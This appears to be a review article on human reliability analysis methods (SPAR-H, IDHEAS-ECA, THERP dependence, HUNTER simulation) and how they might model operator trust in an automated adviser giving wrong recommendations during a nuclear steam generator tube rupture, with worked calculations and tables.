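# Dynamic and simulation-based human reliability models of trust in automated advice

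## Human reliability analysis, trust and reliance

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how, and how often, people fail at safety-critical tasks. Engineers have practised it since the 1950s, and its formal methods grew out of work on nuclear weapons and reactors. A typical HRA question is how likely a control-room crew is to get a task wrong when working with instruments, a written procedure and limited time.

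An automated adviser is any system, AI or not, that recommends a diagnosis or an action which a person may accept or reject. An operator who has one must also decide whether to believe it, and that decision depends partly on how well the adviser has performed so far. Trust rises and falls with experience, but most HRA methods are worksheets that score a task once. It is an open question whether this mismatch makes the estimates inaccurate, and whether simulating trust through an accident would correct them.

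### How a human error enters a risk calculation

Analysts estimate the frequency of accidents at nuclear plants using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models accidents as sequences of equipment and human failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary illustrates this with a parachute jump. The jump is the initiating event. The main parachute either opens or fails. If it fails, the reserve either opens or fails, and if both fail, the jumper dies. Each path through these branches is an event sequence. The analyst calculates its frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch on the path, given the branches before it.

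Some branches in a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) depend on human action. A human failure event is the loss of a component, system or function because someone failed to act or acted wrongly. *The Human Failure event*, by Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth, describes this event as the usual link between human reliability analysis (HRA) and PRA. Its probability is called the human error probability (HEP). To use invented numbers, if a fault occurs once in 100 years of operation and the crew fails to contain it one time in 50, an uncontained fault occurs once in 5,000 years. If the HEP is wrong by a factor of ten, so is that result.

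The NRC distinguishes errors of omission, in which someone fails to do something the system requires, from errors of commission, in which someone does a required thing incorrectly or does something extraneous that contributes to a failure. Bad advice can cause either. The NRC also separates recovered errors from unrecovered ones, and only unrecovered errors count in the PRA, so an operator who follows a wrong recommendation but undoes the damage in time has not caused a human failure event.

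HEPs depend heavily on conditions such as time, stress and the quality of the displays, which are called performance shaping factors (PSFs). The International HRA Empirical Study, published by the NRC, shows how strongly one condition can affect performance. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with a steam generator leak in a full-scale reactor simulator. In the basic version, all fourteen identified and isolated the leaking steam generator. In a harder version, with the same task and definition of failure, the radiation readings that would have pointed to the leak had failed, and seven of the fourteen crews did not complete the task. The samples are small, and no failures in fourteen attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 20 per cent, but the difference between the two versions is hard to attribute to chance.

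A worksheet method turns such conditions into a number by starting from a nominal HEP and adjusting it for the PSFs the analyst has scored. The method can be detailed, as in the NRC's newer IDHEAS-ECA, where the analyst works through detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams before calculating the HEP. It is still static, because the analyst describes the context and the calculation returns one probability for the task. In *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*, Boring, Shirley and colleagues (2014) object that many such methods treat PSFs as independent of one another, although a shortage of time plainly affects stress.

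Dynamic HRA replaces the single scoring with a simulation that updates the operator's state, and with it the HEP, as the event unfolds. *Dynamic human reliability analysis (HRA)*, a literature review, notes that writers do not always define the term. The simulated operator is a computer model that performs the operator's tasks in a simulated plant, and it includes only the influences that its builders knew how to program. An analyst can run it thousands of times and count the failures, or have the software recalculate the PSFs and the resulting HEP at each moment. Boring and colleagues distinguish this kind of simulation from a training or research simulator, in which real people, such as the fourteen crews, sit at the controls of a virtual plant.

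### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers in this field commonly use the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of accepting the advice or leaving the task to the automation. An operator may therefore trust a system without relying on it, for example by intending to use it but running out of time to switch it on.

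Trustworthiness is how good the adviser actually is, regardless of what the operator thinks. Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches the system's capability. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned. They did not step in, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake. They rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

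Reliance without trust is easier to overlook. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have a low opinion of a system and still have to rely on it. Suppose one of the simulator crews that lost their radiation readings had been given a diagnostic program they did not trust. If the program identified the leaking generator and they had no other quick way to find it, they might well have acted on its answer. It would be a mistake to infer from this that they trusted the program.

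Such cases depend partly on self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the adviser. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence tend to leave the task to the automation. In one study of a vehicle navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city, who could find their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

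Lee and See also describe how trust develops. People base it on the system's record (performance), some understanding of how it works (process), and knowledge of what its designers built it to do (purpose). A new system has no record, so early trust may rest almost entirely on purpose. After that, trust and reliance affect each other. People seldom use a system they distrust, and without using it they may learn too little about it for trust to grow. This effect is weaker when the operator can observe the automation without relying on it. That is probably true of a control-room adviser, because an operator can reject a recommendation and still see later whether it was right.

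Trust can also be well calibrated on average but badly wrong at a particular moment. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do. Operators should generally place a good deal of trust in an automated adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time, but none while a faulty sensor is giving it wrong data.

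### Five recommendations during a tube rupture

US nuclear plants already use AI tools. Atomic Canyon, a California company, launched an assistant for them in August 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). By October, most of the country's 94 reactors had adopted some AI tool, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* ("US nuclear reactors begin to adopt AI", 2026). One maker's product mainly helps staff search documents and file paperwork, and Atomic Canyon's chief executive does not expect AI to make operating decisions. An AI that advises operators during an accident is therefore hypothetical but plausible.

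The accident here is a steam generator tube rupture. In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows at high pressure through thin tubes inside the steam generators and boils separate water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive reactor water leaks into the steam side. The NRC's *Issue 67* describes how the affected generator can fill until water reaches the safety valve on the steam line. The accident suits a study of advice because equipment alone does not end it. The utility TU Electric called it the only design-basis accident (one that a plant must be built to withstand) that requires timely and correct action by the operators.

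The order of work is well established. samsinn-wikis' *E-3 — Steam Generator Tube Rupture*, a wiki summary of the emergency procedure, lists four objectives: isolate the ruptured generator, cool the reactor water using the intact generators, lower the reactor's pressure below that of the ruptured generator to stop the leak, and shut off emergency water injection once the shutoff criteria are met.

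Take a plant with three steam generators, A, B and C, and a broken tube in B. During the event the adviser makes five recommendations:

1. Treat the event as a tube rupture and enter that procedure. (Right.)
2. Isolate generator B. (Right.)
3. Cool the reactor water using A and C. (Right.)
4. Stop lowering the reactor's pressure now. (Wrong: the pressure is still above that in B, so the leak goes on.)
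5. Keep the emergency injection running. (Wrong: the criteria for stopping it are met, and the pumps are driving more water through the break.)

The analyst wants the chance that the operator follows both wrong recommendations. Call the chance of following any one wrong recommendation the wrong-advice acceptance probability. The quantity is then

P(follows 4 and 5) = P(follows 4) × P(follows 5, given that 4 was followed).

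The probability of accepting wrong advice twice depends on how the first acceptance affects the probability of the second. If each acceptance had a probability of 0.2 on its own, the probability of both would be 0.04 if the decisions were independent and 0.2 if accepting one guaranteed accepting the other. These probabilities assume the advice is wrong, so the adviser's own error rate is a separate input to the probabilistic risk assessment.

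To fill in the two terms, the analyst needs to know how far the operator trusted the adviser before the event and whether the three good recommendations added to that trust. They may have added little if the operator would have done the same from the procedure. The analyst also needs to know whether the pressure gauges visibly contradict recommendation 4, whether the operator has the self-confidence to prefer the gauges, and how much time there is to look. The level in B keeps rising between recommendations 4 and 5. An operator who notices this and blames the adviser will trust it less by recommendation 5, but one who attributes the rise to the size of the break will not. The analysis also has to include recovery, because emergency guidelines already allow for some errors. For example, ABB-CE's *Steam Generator Tube Rupture Recovery* has operators check radiation and water level after isolating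 a generator and, if they chose the wrong one, reopen it and isolate the right one.

HRA has long assumed that one failure makes the next more likely. *A Dynamic Approach to Modeling Dependence Between Human Failure Events* calls this "error begets error" and proposes instead that errors occur together because the same PSFs influence them. On that view, trust is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of accepting both recommendations 4 and 5. But the shared cause can change between the two decisions. The NRC reports that in another part of the International HRA Empirical Study, every crew that was late in starting an emergency form of core cooling still started it before core damage. Most of the analysts had assumed that the earlier failure would carry over, and their HEPs were too pessimistic. The crews had received new information in the meantime. That result concerns missed actions and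 involved no adviser, so it gives no figure for recommendation 5, but it is a good reason to distrust a fixed rule linking the two decisions.

### Four positions and where they part

Four groups of methods offer the analyst a way through.

- The worksheet position is that trust, or the quality of the adviser, can go in as a fixed factor, and that one careful score is close enough.
- The position behind HUNTER, a software tool from Idaho National Laboratory (2024), is that a simulated operator should work through the plant's procedures while the software recalculates the PSFs, so that trust could become one more factor that moves.
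- Cognitive crew simulation, in the family of models known as IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in Crew), starts from how operators take in information and make decisions, so that accepting or rejecting advice comes out of the simulated thinking.
- Trust modellers, whose work Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, survey, write equations for trust itself, typically making its present level depend on its previous level and on how the automation has just performed.

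The most basic disagreement is whether modelling trust as it changes affects the result. A fixed factor set at the right average might give almost the same probability as a full simulation, which would make the simulation unnecessary. Another disagreement is whether trust drives reliance at all. Raees and Papangelis cite recent evidence that measures of trust do not show whether people accept good advice and reject bad, which is what recommendations 4 and 5 require. A model could therefore track an operator's trust perfectly and still fail to predict what the operator does.

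Lee and See find that trust falls gradually after a fault and recovers gradually. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a founding experiment that followed trust through 60 trials over three days in a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. A tube rupture involves five recommendations in a single event, so trust that shifts over days may hardly change during it.

The last dispute is over whether anyone has checked the models against real operators. Boring and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated the accuracy of human error probability (HEP) predictions. They were writing about the older static methods, which the International HRA Empirical Study had found to give markedly different HEPs for the same events. A simulation of trust adds assumptions about how trust starts, changes and affects what operators do, each of which also needs checking.

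## The case for worksheets

An analyst who needed a probability for recommendations 4 and 5 by the end of the week would probably use SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis method. The calculation takes a few sheets of paper and some arithmetic. Idaho National Laboratory developed the method for the NRC, which published the manual, NUREG/CR-6883, in 2005. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (2007), Boring and Blackman called it easy to use and reported that industry and regulators used it widely.

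### One SPAR-H calculation

The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting confusing readings to deciding to act, and its nominal HEP is 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button or turning a dial, and its nominal HEP is 0.001. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out.

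The analyst then scores eight PSFs: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics and human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each level of each PSF has a multiplier. A nominal level multiplies by 1, a harmful one by more and a helpful one by less, so that

HEP = nominal HEP × product of the eight multipliers.

Two levels, inadequate time and an unfit operator, bypass the arithmetic and set the HEP to 1.

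In the tube rupture, the crew must decide when to stop lowering the reactor's pressure. With no adviser and every PSF nominal, diagnosis contributes 0.01 and action 0.001, so the HEP is about 0.011. If the pressure gauges have failed, the analyst, for the diagnosis part, scores the interface as "missing/misleading" (×50), stress as high (×2) and the task as moderately complex (×2). The product is 200, and 200 × 0.01 is 2, which cannot be a probability.

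The manual has a correction for such cases, which the analyst applies when three or more PSFs are negative. If N is the nominal HEP and C the product of the multipliers,

corrected HEP = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1).

Here that gives 2 / 2.99, or 0.67. The ordinary calculation multiplies the probability of failure by C, but the correction multiplies the odds, so the answer can never reach 1. Oddly, adding a third negative PSF can also lower the HEP. With only failed gauges and high stress, two PSFs are negative, so no correction applies and the HEP is 50 × 2 × 0.01 = 1. If the task is also more complex, the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.67.

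Whaley and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, which applies the correction when the plain product would exceed 1. Multipliers of 10, 2 and 2 give 0.29 under the manual's rule and 0.4 under theirs. This difference is small by the field's standards, and how analysts score the PSFs matters far more than the arithmetic. Whaley and colleagues advise leaving a PSF at nominal unless it clearly drives performance in the task, and not counting one influence twice. For example, if a task takes longer because it is complex, the analyst should penalise either time or complexity, whichever is the main problem.

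### Where an adviser fits on the worksheet

SPAR-H has no factor for trust in an adviser or reliance on one, so the analyst has to enter it under another heading. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) suggest several in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*. The interface is the obvious choice, because SPAR-H already counts the adequacy of computer software there. The analyst could also consider complexity, or whether operators have enough training to deal with the adviser. Another option is to treat the adviser as a colleague and score teamwork under work processes, where SPAR-H puts crew dynamics. Skogstad and colleagues thought, however, that regarding an AI as more like a person than software still seemed like science fiction.

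The table shows the diagnosis HEP for each choice when every other PSF stays nominal.

| Where the analyst enters the adviser | Level | Multiplier | Diagnosis HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Good | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Work processes (teamwork) | Poor | 2 | 0.02 |
| Complexity | Moderately complex | 2 | 0.02 |
| Complexity | Highly complex | 5 | 0.05 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | 0.1 |
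| Interface | Poor | 10 | 0.1 |
| Interface | Missing/misleading | 50 | 0.5 |

The adviser, the crew and the plant are the same in every row, and the highest HEP is a hundred times the lowest.

Part of the spread disappears once the analyst specifies whether the advice is right. Over a year of operation, an adviser that is usually right might justify scoring the interface "good". The HEP for recommendation 4, however, assumes the advice is wrong, which makes "good" hard to defend. "Missing/misleading" seems the natural score, since Whaley and colleagues apply it to inaccurate instrumentation. But the pressure gauges still work during recommendation 4, so the crew can get the correct information elsewhere, and an analyst who gave weight to that could reasonably choose "poor". Whether the HEP is 0.1 or 0.5 therefore depends on how the analyst reads a definition written for gauges.

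The HEP of 0.5 applies only when the adviser is wrong, so it can reasonably exceed the range of 0.0001 to 0.1 that Whaley and colleagues expect for typical HEPs after an initiating event. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) mentions AI engineers who talk of correct answers 94 per cent of the time. If an adviser were wrong the other 6 per cent of the time, the probability of this error in the PRA would be 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03, which is within the usual range. An analyst who forgot the 0.06 would overstate that probability by a factor of about seventeen.

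Recording an operator's attitude on the worksheet has a precedent. Whaley and colleagues' example of missing information is an instrument with such a bad history that operators ignore it even when it is correct. The analyst scores this learned distrust once, as a fixed condition of the control room, and could do the same for an adviser that the crew had given up on.

### What IDHEAS-ECA offers instead

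The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, requires the analyst to specify how the failure happens. An operator who follows recommendation 4 might never look at the pressure gauge, which is a failure of detection. The operator might look but explain the reading away, which is a failure of understanding. Or the operator might see the conflict clearly and defer to the adviser anyway, which is a failure of decision-making. Each failure mode has its own probability. For an analyst interested in reliance, this is an improvement over SPAR-H because the failures have different remedies. A more prominent gauge would help the operator who never looked but probably not the one who deferred.

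The method also combines factors differently from SPAR-H. Three of its twenty performance-influencing factors (its name for PSFs) set a base HEP for each failure mode: scenario familiarity, the availability and reliability of information, and task complexity. If their separate contributions are a, b and c, the base is the probabilistic sum 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). The other seventeen factors modify the base additively. Two modifiers with weights of 10 and 5 multiply it by 1 + 9 + 4 = 14, whereas SPAR-H would multiply it by 10 × 5 = 50. The analyst separately estimates the chance that the crew runs out of time and combines it with the chance of a cognitive failure.

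At the NRC's request, researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed developers of HRA methods to examine the technical basis for separating base HEPs from modifiers and for using addition. The NRC also supplies software for documenting the analysis and calculating the HEP, along with the human error data it is based on.

Wrong advice fits fairly well under reliability of information, one of the twenty factors. Another factor, how transparent the plant's instrumentation and control systems are to the staff, suits an opaque adviser better than anything in SPAR-H. Trust is not one of the factors. The analyst can describe a trusting operator more precisely than in SPAR-H but still has to choose a fixed level for each factor.

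### How one acceptance affects the next

The analyst has estimated the probability that the operator follows recommendation 4 and now needs the probability that an operator who followed 4 also follows recommendation 5. For this step SPAR-H draws on the Technique for Human-Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. The analyst finds p, the HEP of the second task on its own, and then chooses one of five levels of dependence. The table shows two cases, one in which each wrong recommendation has an acceptance probability of 0.1 on its own and one in which that probability is 0.5.

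| Dependence | HEP of the second task after a first failure | Second, then both, if p = 0.1 | Second, then both, if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.10, 0.010 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.145, 0.015 | 0.53, 0.26 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.23, 0.023 | 0.57, 0.29 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.55, 0.055 | 0.75, 0.38 |
| Complete | 1 | 1, 0.10 | 1, 0.50 |

Each formula moves p a fixed fraction of the way towards 1: a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. When p is small, the result therefore depends almost entirely on the level. For example, an error with a probability of 0.001 on its own has a probability of about 0.05 under low dependence. The choice of level can change the probability of both acceptances by a factor of up to ten when p is 0.1, but by no more than two when p is 0.5.

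The analyst chooses the level of dependence from a table in the SPAR-H manual, based on whether the two tasks involve the same crew, are close in time, happen in the same place and have new cues between them. Recommendations 4 and 5 reach the same crew at the same panel within minutes, and for that combination the table gives complete dependence. Whaley and colleagues discourage applying the table mechanically. They consider dependence between whole human failure events exceptional, and say the analyst has to find a wrong mindset that lasts from one event to the next. The reasons they list for why one might last include misleading feedback and operators disbelieving their instruments.

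Both could apply here. A crew that follows recommendation 4 against the gauges is disbelieving its instruments, and an adviser with an incorrect assessment of the plant will keep giving misleading feedback. This is a reasonable argument for high dependence. If the rising level in generator B makes the crew reconsider, both the mindset and the dependence disappear.

Whaley and colleagues also expect a second person checking an operator's work to miss the same error if the two know and trust each other and the checker does not use a form. An operator reviewing an adviser's recommendation is in much the same position as that checker. But Whaley and colleagues limit the rule to recovery steps carried out over the operator's shoulder, so the comparison only suggests how an analyst might reason.

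Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, accept that dependence levels are simple and fit easily into a PRA. They object that analysts apply them after estimating the HEPs, often without modelling what makes one failure lead to another. They propose a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability on each link. When two failures share a cause, the first is evidence about that cause, and the network uses it to update the probability of the second.

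The method works for trust, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all operators trust the adviser highly and follow any wrong recommendation with probability 0.35, while the rest do so with probability 0.05. The average is 0.2. An operator who has followed recommendation 4 is probably one of the trusting ones (0.175/0.2, or 87.5 per cent), so the chance of following recommendation 5 is 0.875 × 0.35 + 0.125 × 0.05, or 0.31. THERP's moderate dependence, applied to the same average, also gives 0.31. Differences between operators alone linked the two decisions, since nobody's trust changed between them. A worksheet user who picked the right level would have got the same answer with one line of arithmetic.

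Recommendations 1 to 3 are harder to handle. They were right and the crew followed them, so HRA counts them as successes. HRA usually treats an earlier success as a sign that later errors are less likely. Whaley and colleagues take a success between two failures as a possible sign that the crew has dropped its wrong mindset. In Cheng and colleagues' case study of opening relief valves by hand after a loss of power, success at one step lowered the HEP of the next. With an adviser, three successes may instead raise the operator's trust and so make the operator more likely to follow the wrong fourth recommendation.

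A worksheet user can deal with this by scoring recommendation 4 for an operator who has just received three pieces of good advice. That works for this event, but a different history would need a different score, and by the fifth recommendation there are sixteen possible records of right and wrong advice. An analyst could sort these records into a few groups, or ignore them by arguing that trust barely changes within one accident.

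### The defence

Bye, who works on the Halden Human-Technology-Organization Project in Norway, makes the most general argument for keeping existing methods. Safety requirements for nuclear plants will stay very high whatever the technology, and engineers will still need a PRA to judge whether they have met them. New technology can bring new ways to fail, as digital automation already has. Bye doubts that AI adds more, because "it is the human role towards technology that is important". Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so analysts can keep using them.

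Recommendation 4, for example, could come from a language model or from a rule-based program of the 1990s. Either way, the operator reads an instruction on a screen to stop lowering the pressure and has to choose between trusting it and trusting a gauge. The time, the procedure, the consequences and the ways the operator could go wrong are the same.

The argument is a good reason to keep the worksheet's categories, but it gives less support to the numbers. Two advisers can fill the same role with different track records, and crews would probably rely on them differently. The analyst therefore needs to know about the crew's attitude to the adviser as well as the adviser's role. Bye's "maybe not" on new failure modes is a judgement without data behind it.

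A worksheet is easy to trace because the analyst writes down a reason for each score. A reviewer who finds "misleading" too harsh can change the multiplier from 50 to 10 and see how the human error probability changes. Tracing that probability back through thousands of simulation runs takes much longer. Regulators also know the method, and Whaley and colleagues wrote their guidance for the NRC's own risk analysts.

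With a worksheet, an analyst can work out every row of the interface table in a few minutes and see whether uncertainty about the HEP matters. If the frequency of core damage hardly changes between an HEP of 0.02 and one of 0.5, perhaps because other safety systems would cope, a detailed model of trust is unnecessary. If it changes a great deal, the analyst at least knows which number is worth measuring by experiment. A simulation can do the same, but only after someone has built it and chosen values for how trust starts, grows and falls.

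### Old multipliers, changing systems and operator drift

Skogstad and colleagues are well placed to criticise the worksheets, since Ronald Boring, one of the three, also co-wrote the 2011 guidance and the study of where the multipliers came from. They grant that static methods stay in use for a long time, and analysts in many industries still use THERP's numbers, which describe control rooms of 1983. But they worry that an AI-based adviser departs further from those conditions than earlier technology did.

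The multipliers are easy to criticise because nobody set them with an AI adviser in mind. Boring and Blackman trace them to THERP and other sources, with expert judgement filling the gaps. A worksheet user can fairly reply that simulation has the same problem, because the dynamic version of SPAR-H starts from the same multipliers. Skogstad and colleagues say that the ideal solution within static HRA would be new task types and context factors designed for AI, which the analyst would still apply with a worksheet. These points do not justify ×50 for a wrong recommendation, but the missing data affect simulations too, and experiments in which crews receive wrong advice would help the worksheet as much as the alternatives.

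Another objection is that the adviser may change. Skogstad and colleagues argue that an AI system must be allowed to learn for users to get its full capabilities, and that an analysis of it then soon goes out of date. A plant could instead freeze the software and repeat the analysis with each new version. Bye's account gives this some support, since engineers can to some extent verify that a machine-learning system returns the same output for the same input, though Bye is much less confident about language models. A nuclear plant would probably accept a less capable adviser if it were stable. But the operator would still learn from every recommendation, and a model of trust is meant to capture that change.

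The objection about drift concerns the operator, whom Skogstad and colleagues expect high-hazard industries to keep in the decision loop, at least for exceptions. As the adviser improves, the operator may check it less, lose skill and react more slowly, until they are in the loop only officially. Because the change is gradual, an analyst is likely to keep scoring the operator described in the job specification. Skogstad and colleagues think it would be easy to be too optimistic about people who rarely do anything but must take control in an emergency. Bye similarly asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring.

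Drift of this kind takes months or years, so an analyst who repeats the worksheet scoring every year can follow it without a simulation. SPAR-H also has places to record it. Whaley and colleagues allow a low score for training when operators rarely practise an important skill, which multiplies the diagnosis HEP by 10. They include boredom and overconfidence under fitness for duty, and note that performance typically drops after about half an hour of continuous monitoring. A degraded fitness score multiplies the HEP by 5. A cautious analyst could apply both multipliers from the start and treat the result as an upper estimate, provided that the lack of practice and the degraded fitness are separate problems.

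An analyst cannot learn from the worksheet how far the drift has gone, so someone has to watch the operators. Bye suggests giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert, which he calls "a wild idea". This would be safe in a training simulator, where the analyst could also count how often crews accept bad advice. The count might be too low, because operators who expect bad advice will probably check more carefully.

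## The case for a procedure-driven simulated operator: HUNTER

A worksheet user has to score recommendation 5 before a crew receives it. By then, the level in generator B has risen, several minutes have passed and the crew may be more stressed. HUNTER (the Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability) recalculates such conditions at each step of the procedures its simulated operator follows. "Unimodel" means a simplified model of cognition, and simplicity is the main argument for the software.

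Idaho National Laboratory already had software for dynamic PRA, which simulates an accident many times with equipment failing at different moments. These simulations modeled human actions crudely. *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2022) reports that they often gave an action one of SPAR-H's two starting error probabilities, 0.01 or 0.001, regardless of what was happening in the plant. *Integration of Human Reliability Analysis Models into the Simulation-Based Framework* (Boring, Mandelli and colleagues, 2016) points out that an analyst could not score the PSFs by hand in each of thousands of runs.

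Ulrich and colleagues feared that a full cognitive model, the obvious remedy, would make the simulation too cumbersome for wide use. Procedures are a simpler guide to behaviour, since they already set out what to do at each branch and crews rely on them in emergencies. Boring and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this shortcut in the 2016 report, noting that performance varies considerably even under strict procedures and that experienced operators may go beyond them.

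In the *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER 3.0) User Guide*, Boring, Lew and colleagues (2024) see little value in using HUNTER for familiar tasks that worksheets already handle well. They intend it for complex or poorly understood situations, including new technology in the control room, and an AI adviser would fall into that category.

### From framework to software

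The 2016 version was a collection of methods. It combined a dynamic form of SPAR-H with a new way of estimating times and errors for small tasks, and linked both to RELAP-7, a code that calculates heat and water flow in the reactor. The developers demonstrated it on a station blackout, in which the plant loses its electricity supplies, with complexity as the only PSF.

HUNTER 2, from 2022, is a standalone program with three main modules. The task module holds the procedures, the individual module calculates the PSFs, and the environment module supplies the plant's state. HUNTER 3, from 2024, comes packaged with Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Idaho developed for experiments. Rancor runs much faster than real time, which a full training simulator cannot do. People can also operate it using the same procedures, so researchers can compare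 real and simulated operators on the same task.

The times and basic HEPs come from GOMS-HRA. GOMS (Goals, Operators, Methods and Selection rules) is a technique from 1980s research on human-computer interaction. Its simplest version predicts how long a computer task takes by adding up standard times for small actions, such as 1.1 seconds for pointing with a mouse. GOMS-HRA applies the idea to a control room. The analyst labels each procedure step with one or two small actions, each of which has its own HEP and range of times. Boring, Ulrich and colleagues (2022), in *Software Implementation and Demonstration of the Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability*, give these values for the control room:

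| Small action | Basic HEP | Range of times, 5th to 95th percentile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Look for information on the control boards | 0.001 | 2.4–29.9 |
| Perform a physical action on the control boards | 0.001 | 1.3–65.3 |
| Select or set a value | 0.001 | 3.0–115.6 |
| Receive an instruction | 0.001 | 1.5–31.8 |
| Give an instruction | 0.003 | 3.4–40.7 |
| Decide with a procedure | 0.001 | 2.6–152.8 |
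| Decide without a procedure | 0.01 | not given |

The times come from experiments with real operators in the laboratory's simulator, and the HEPs come from THERP. An analyst who wanted to include an adviser would have to choose whether following a recommendation counts as receiving an instruction or as deciding without a procedure, which has ten times the HEP.

### One pass through the loop

Ulrich and colleagues illustrate the loop with step 16 of an emergency procedure, in which the operator checks that the pressure in the containment building has stayed below 10 pounds per square inch.

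1. The task module reads the step. The procedure has two columns, with the instruction on the left and, on the right, what to do if the plant does not respond as expected.
2. The environment module returns the pressure in the simulated plant, which is 11.2. The condition is false, so the correct route is through the right-hand column, where the operator has to confirm that the containment spray has started and stop the reactor coolant pumps.
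3. The individual module works out the PSFs and multiplies the basic HEP by them. With a basic HEP of 0.01, a stress multiplier of 10 and an available-time multiplier of 0.5, the result is 0.05. (The published diagram has 0.8, which does not follow from these inputs.)
4. The software calculates how long the step takes, here 44.3 seconds, and moves the plant forward by that amount.
5. The software determines whether the operator has performed the step correctly, and the task module goes on to the next one.

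The last of these operations has changed between versions. In the 2022 software, a step fails if its HEP exceeds a threshold the analyst sets, so two steps with the same HEP always have the same result. HUNTER 3 samples errors at random, which is closer to what a probability means.

Ulrich and colleagues give the analyst two ways to model a failed step. The simulated operator can repeat the step and lose time, or take the wrong column of the procedure and continue from there. They admit they do not know when each is appropriate, and suggest that a later version could distinguish kinds of error, such as reading the wrong value.

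A run ends when the procedure is complete or when the plant passes a limit that counts as failure. Over many runs, the share that fail estimates the HEP, and the recorded times form a distribution. Estimating a small HEP takes many runs. If the true value is 0.001, a batch of 500 runs will contain no failures about 60 per cent of the time.

The main advantage over a worksheet is the feedback between operator and plant. Boring, Lew and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coupling in the HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Framework*, write it as a pair of equations. If h is what the operator does and s is the state of the plant,

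h(t + 1) = H(h(t), s(t)) and s(t + 1) = S(s(t), h(t)).

The operator's response time and the plant's condition affect each other, so neither can be worked out in advance without the other. In one example, a response takes between one and five minutes. In the slower runs, the plant deteriorates, more alarms sound, stress rises and the operator slows down further. An analyst who fed a fixed distribution of response times into the plant model would miss this feedback. HUNTER's link to RELAP5-3D, another code for reactor heat and water flow, had the same limitation because the two programs exchanged data only at the beginning or end of a run. Rancor and HUNTER exchange data throughout the run.

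The same feedback would help with the tube rupture. An operator who follows recommendation 4 lets the leak continue, and a suitable plant model would calculate how far the level in B has risen by the time of recommendation 5. A worksheet user has to estimate that separately.

### How the PSFs recalculate themselves

The 2016 work produced an equation for complexity. With the coefficients rounded, it is

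complexity = 1.268 × (offsite power lost) + 1.268 × (diesel generators lost) + 1.268 × (batteries lost) − 0.00025 × temperature − 0.00507 × power + 1.651.

Each of the three losses counts as 1 if it has happened and 0 if not. If we assume that power is a percentage and the temperature is 600, complexity is 0.99 at full power with every supply working, almost exactly SPAR-H's nominal multiplier of 1. With the reactor shut down and all three supplies lost, it is 5.3, close to SPAR-H's 5 for a highly complex task.

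The developers derived the equation for a blackout, which it suits, but it would be little use in the tube rupture. With the reactor shut down and the electricity still on, it gives 1.5 regardless of whether the pressure gauges work or the adviser is right. In HUNTER 2, the analyst sets complexity by hand again.

The rules for available time are more general. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool*, a companion paper on the PSFs, treat diagnosis and action differently. For diagnosis, the multiplier is 1 if 30 minutes or less remain. If more remains, it is 0.01 when the time left is over twice what the task needs, and 0.1 otherwise. For an action, the multiplier is 0.01 if at least 50 times the necessary time remains, 0.1 if at least five times remains, and 1 below that. In both cases the task fails if it no longer fits. Their example is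 a 50-second task with a limit of 3,000 seconds:

| Task starts at (seconds) | Time left (seconds) | Diagnosis multiplier | Action multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 600 | 2,400 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,100 | 1,900 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
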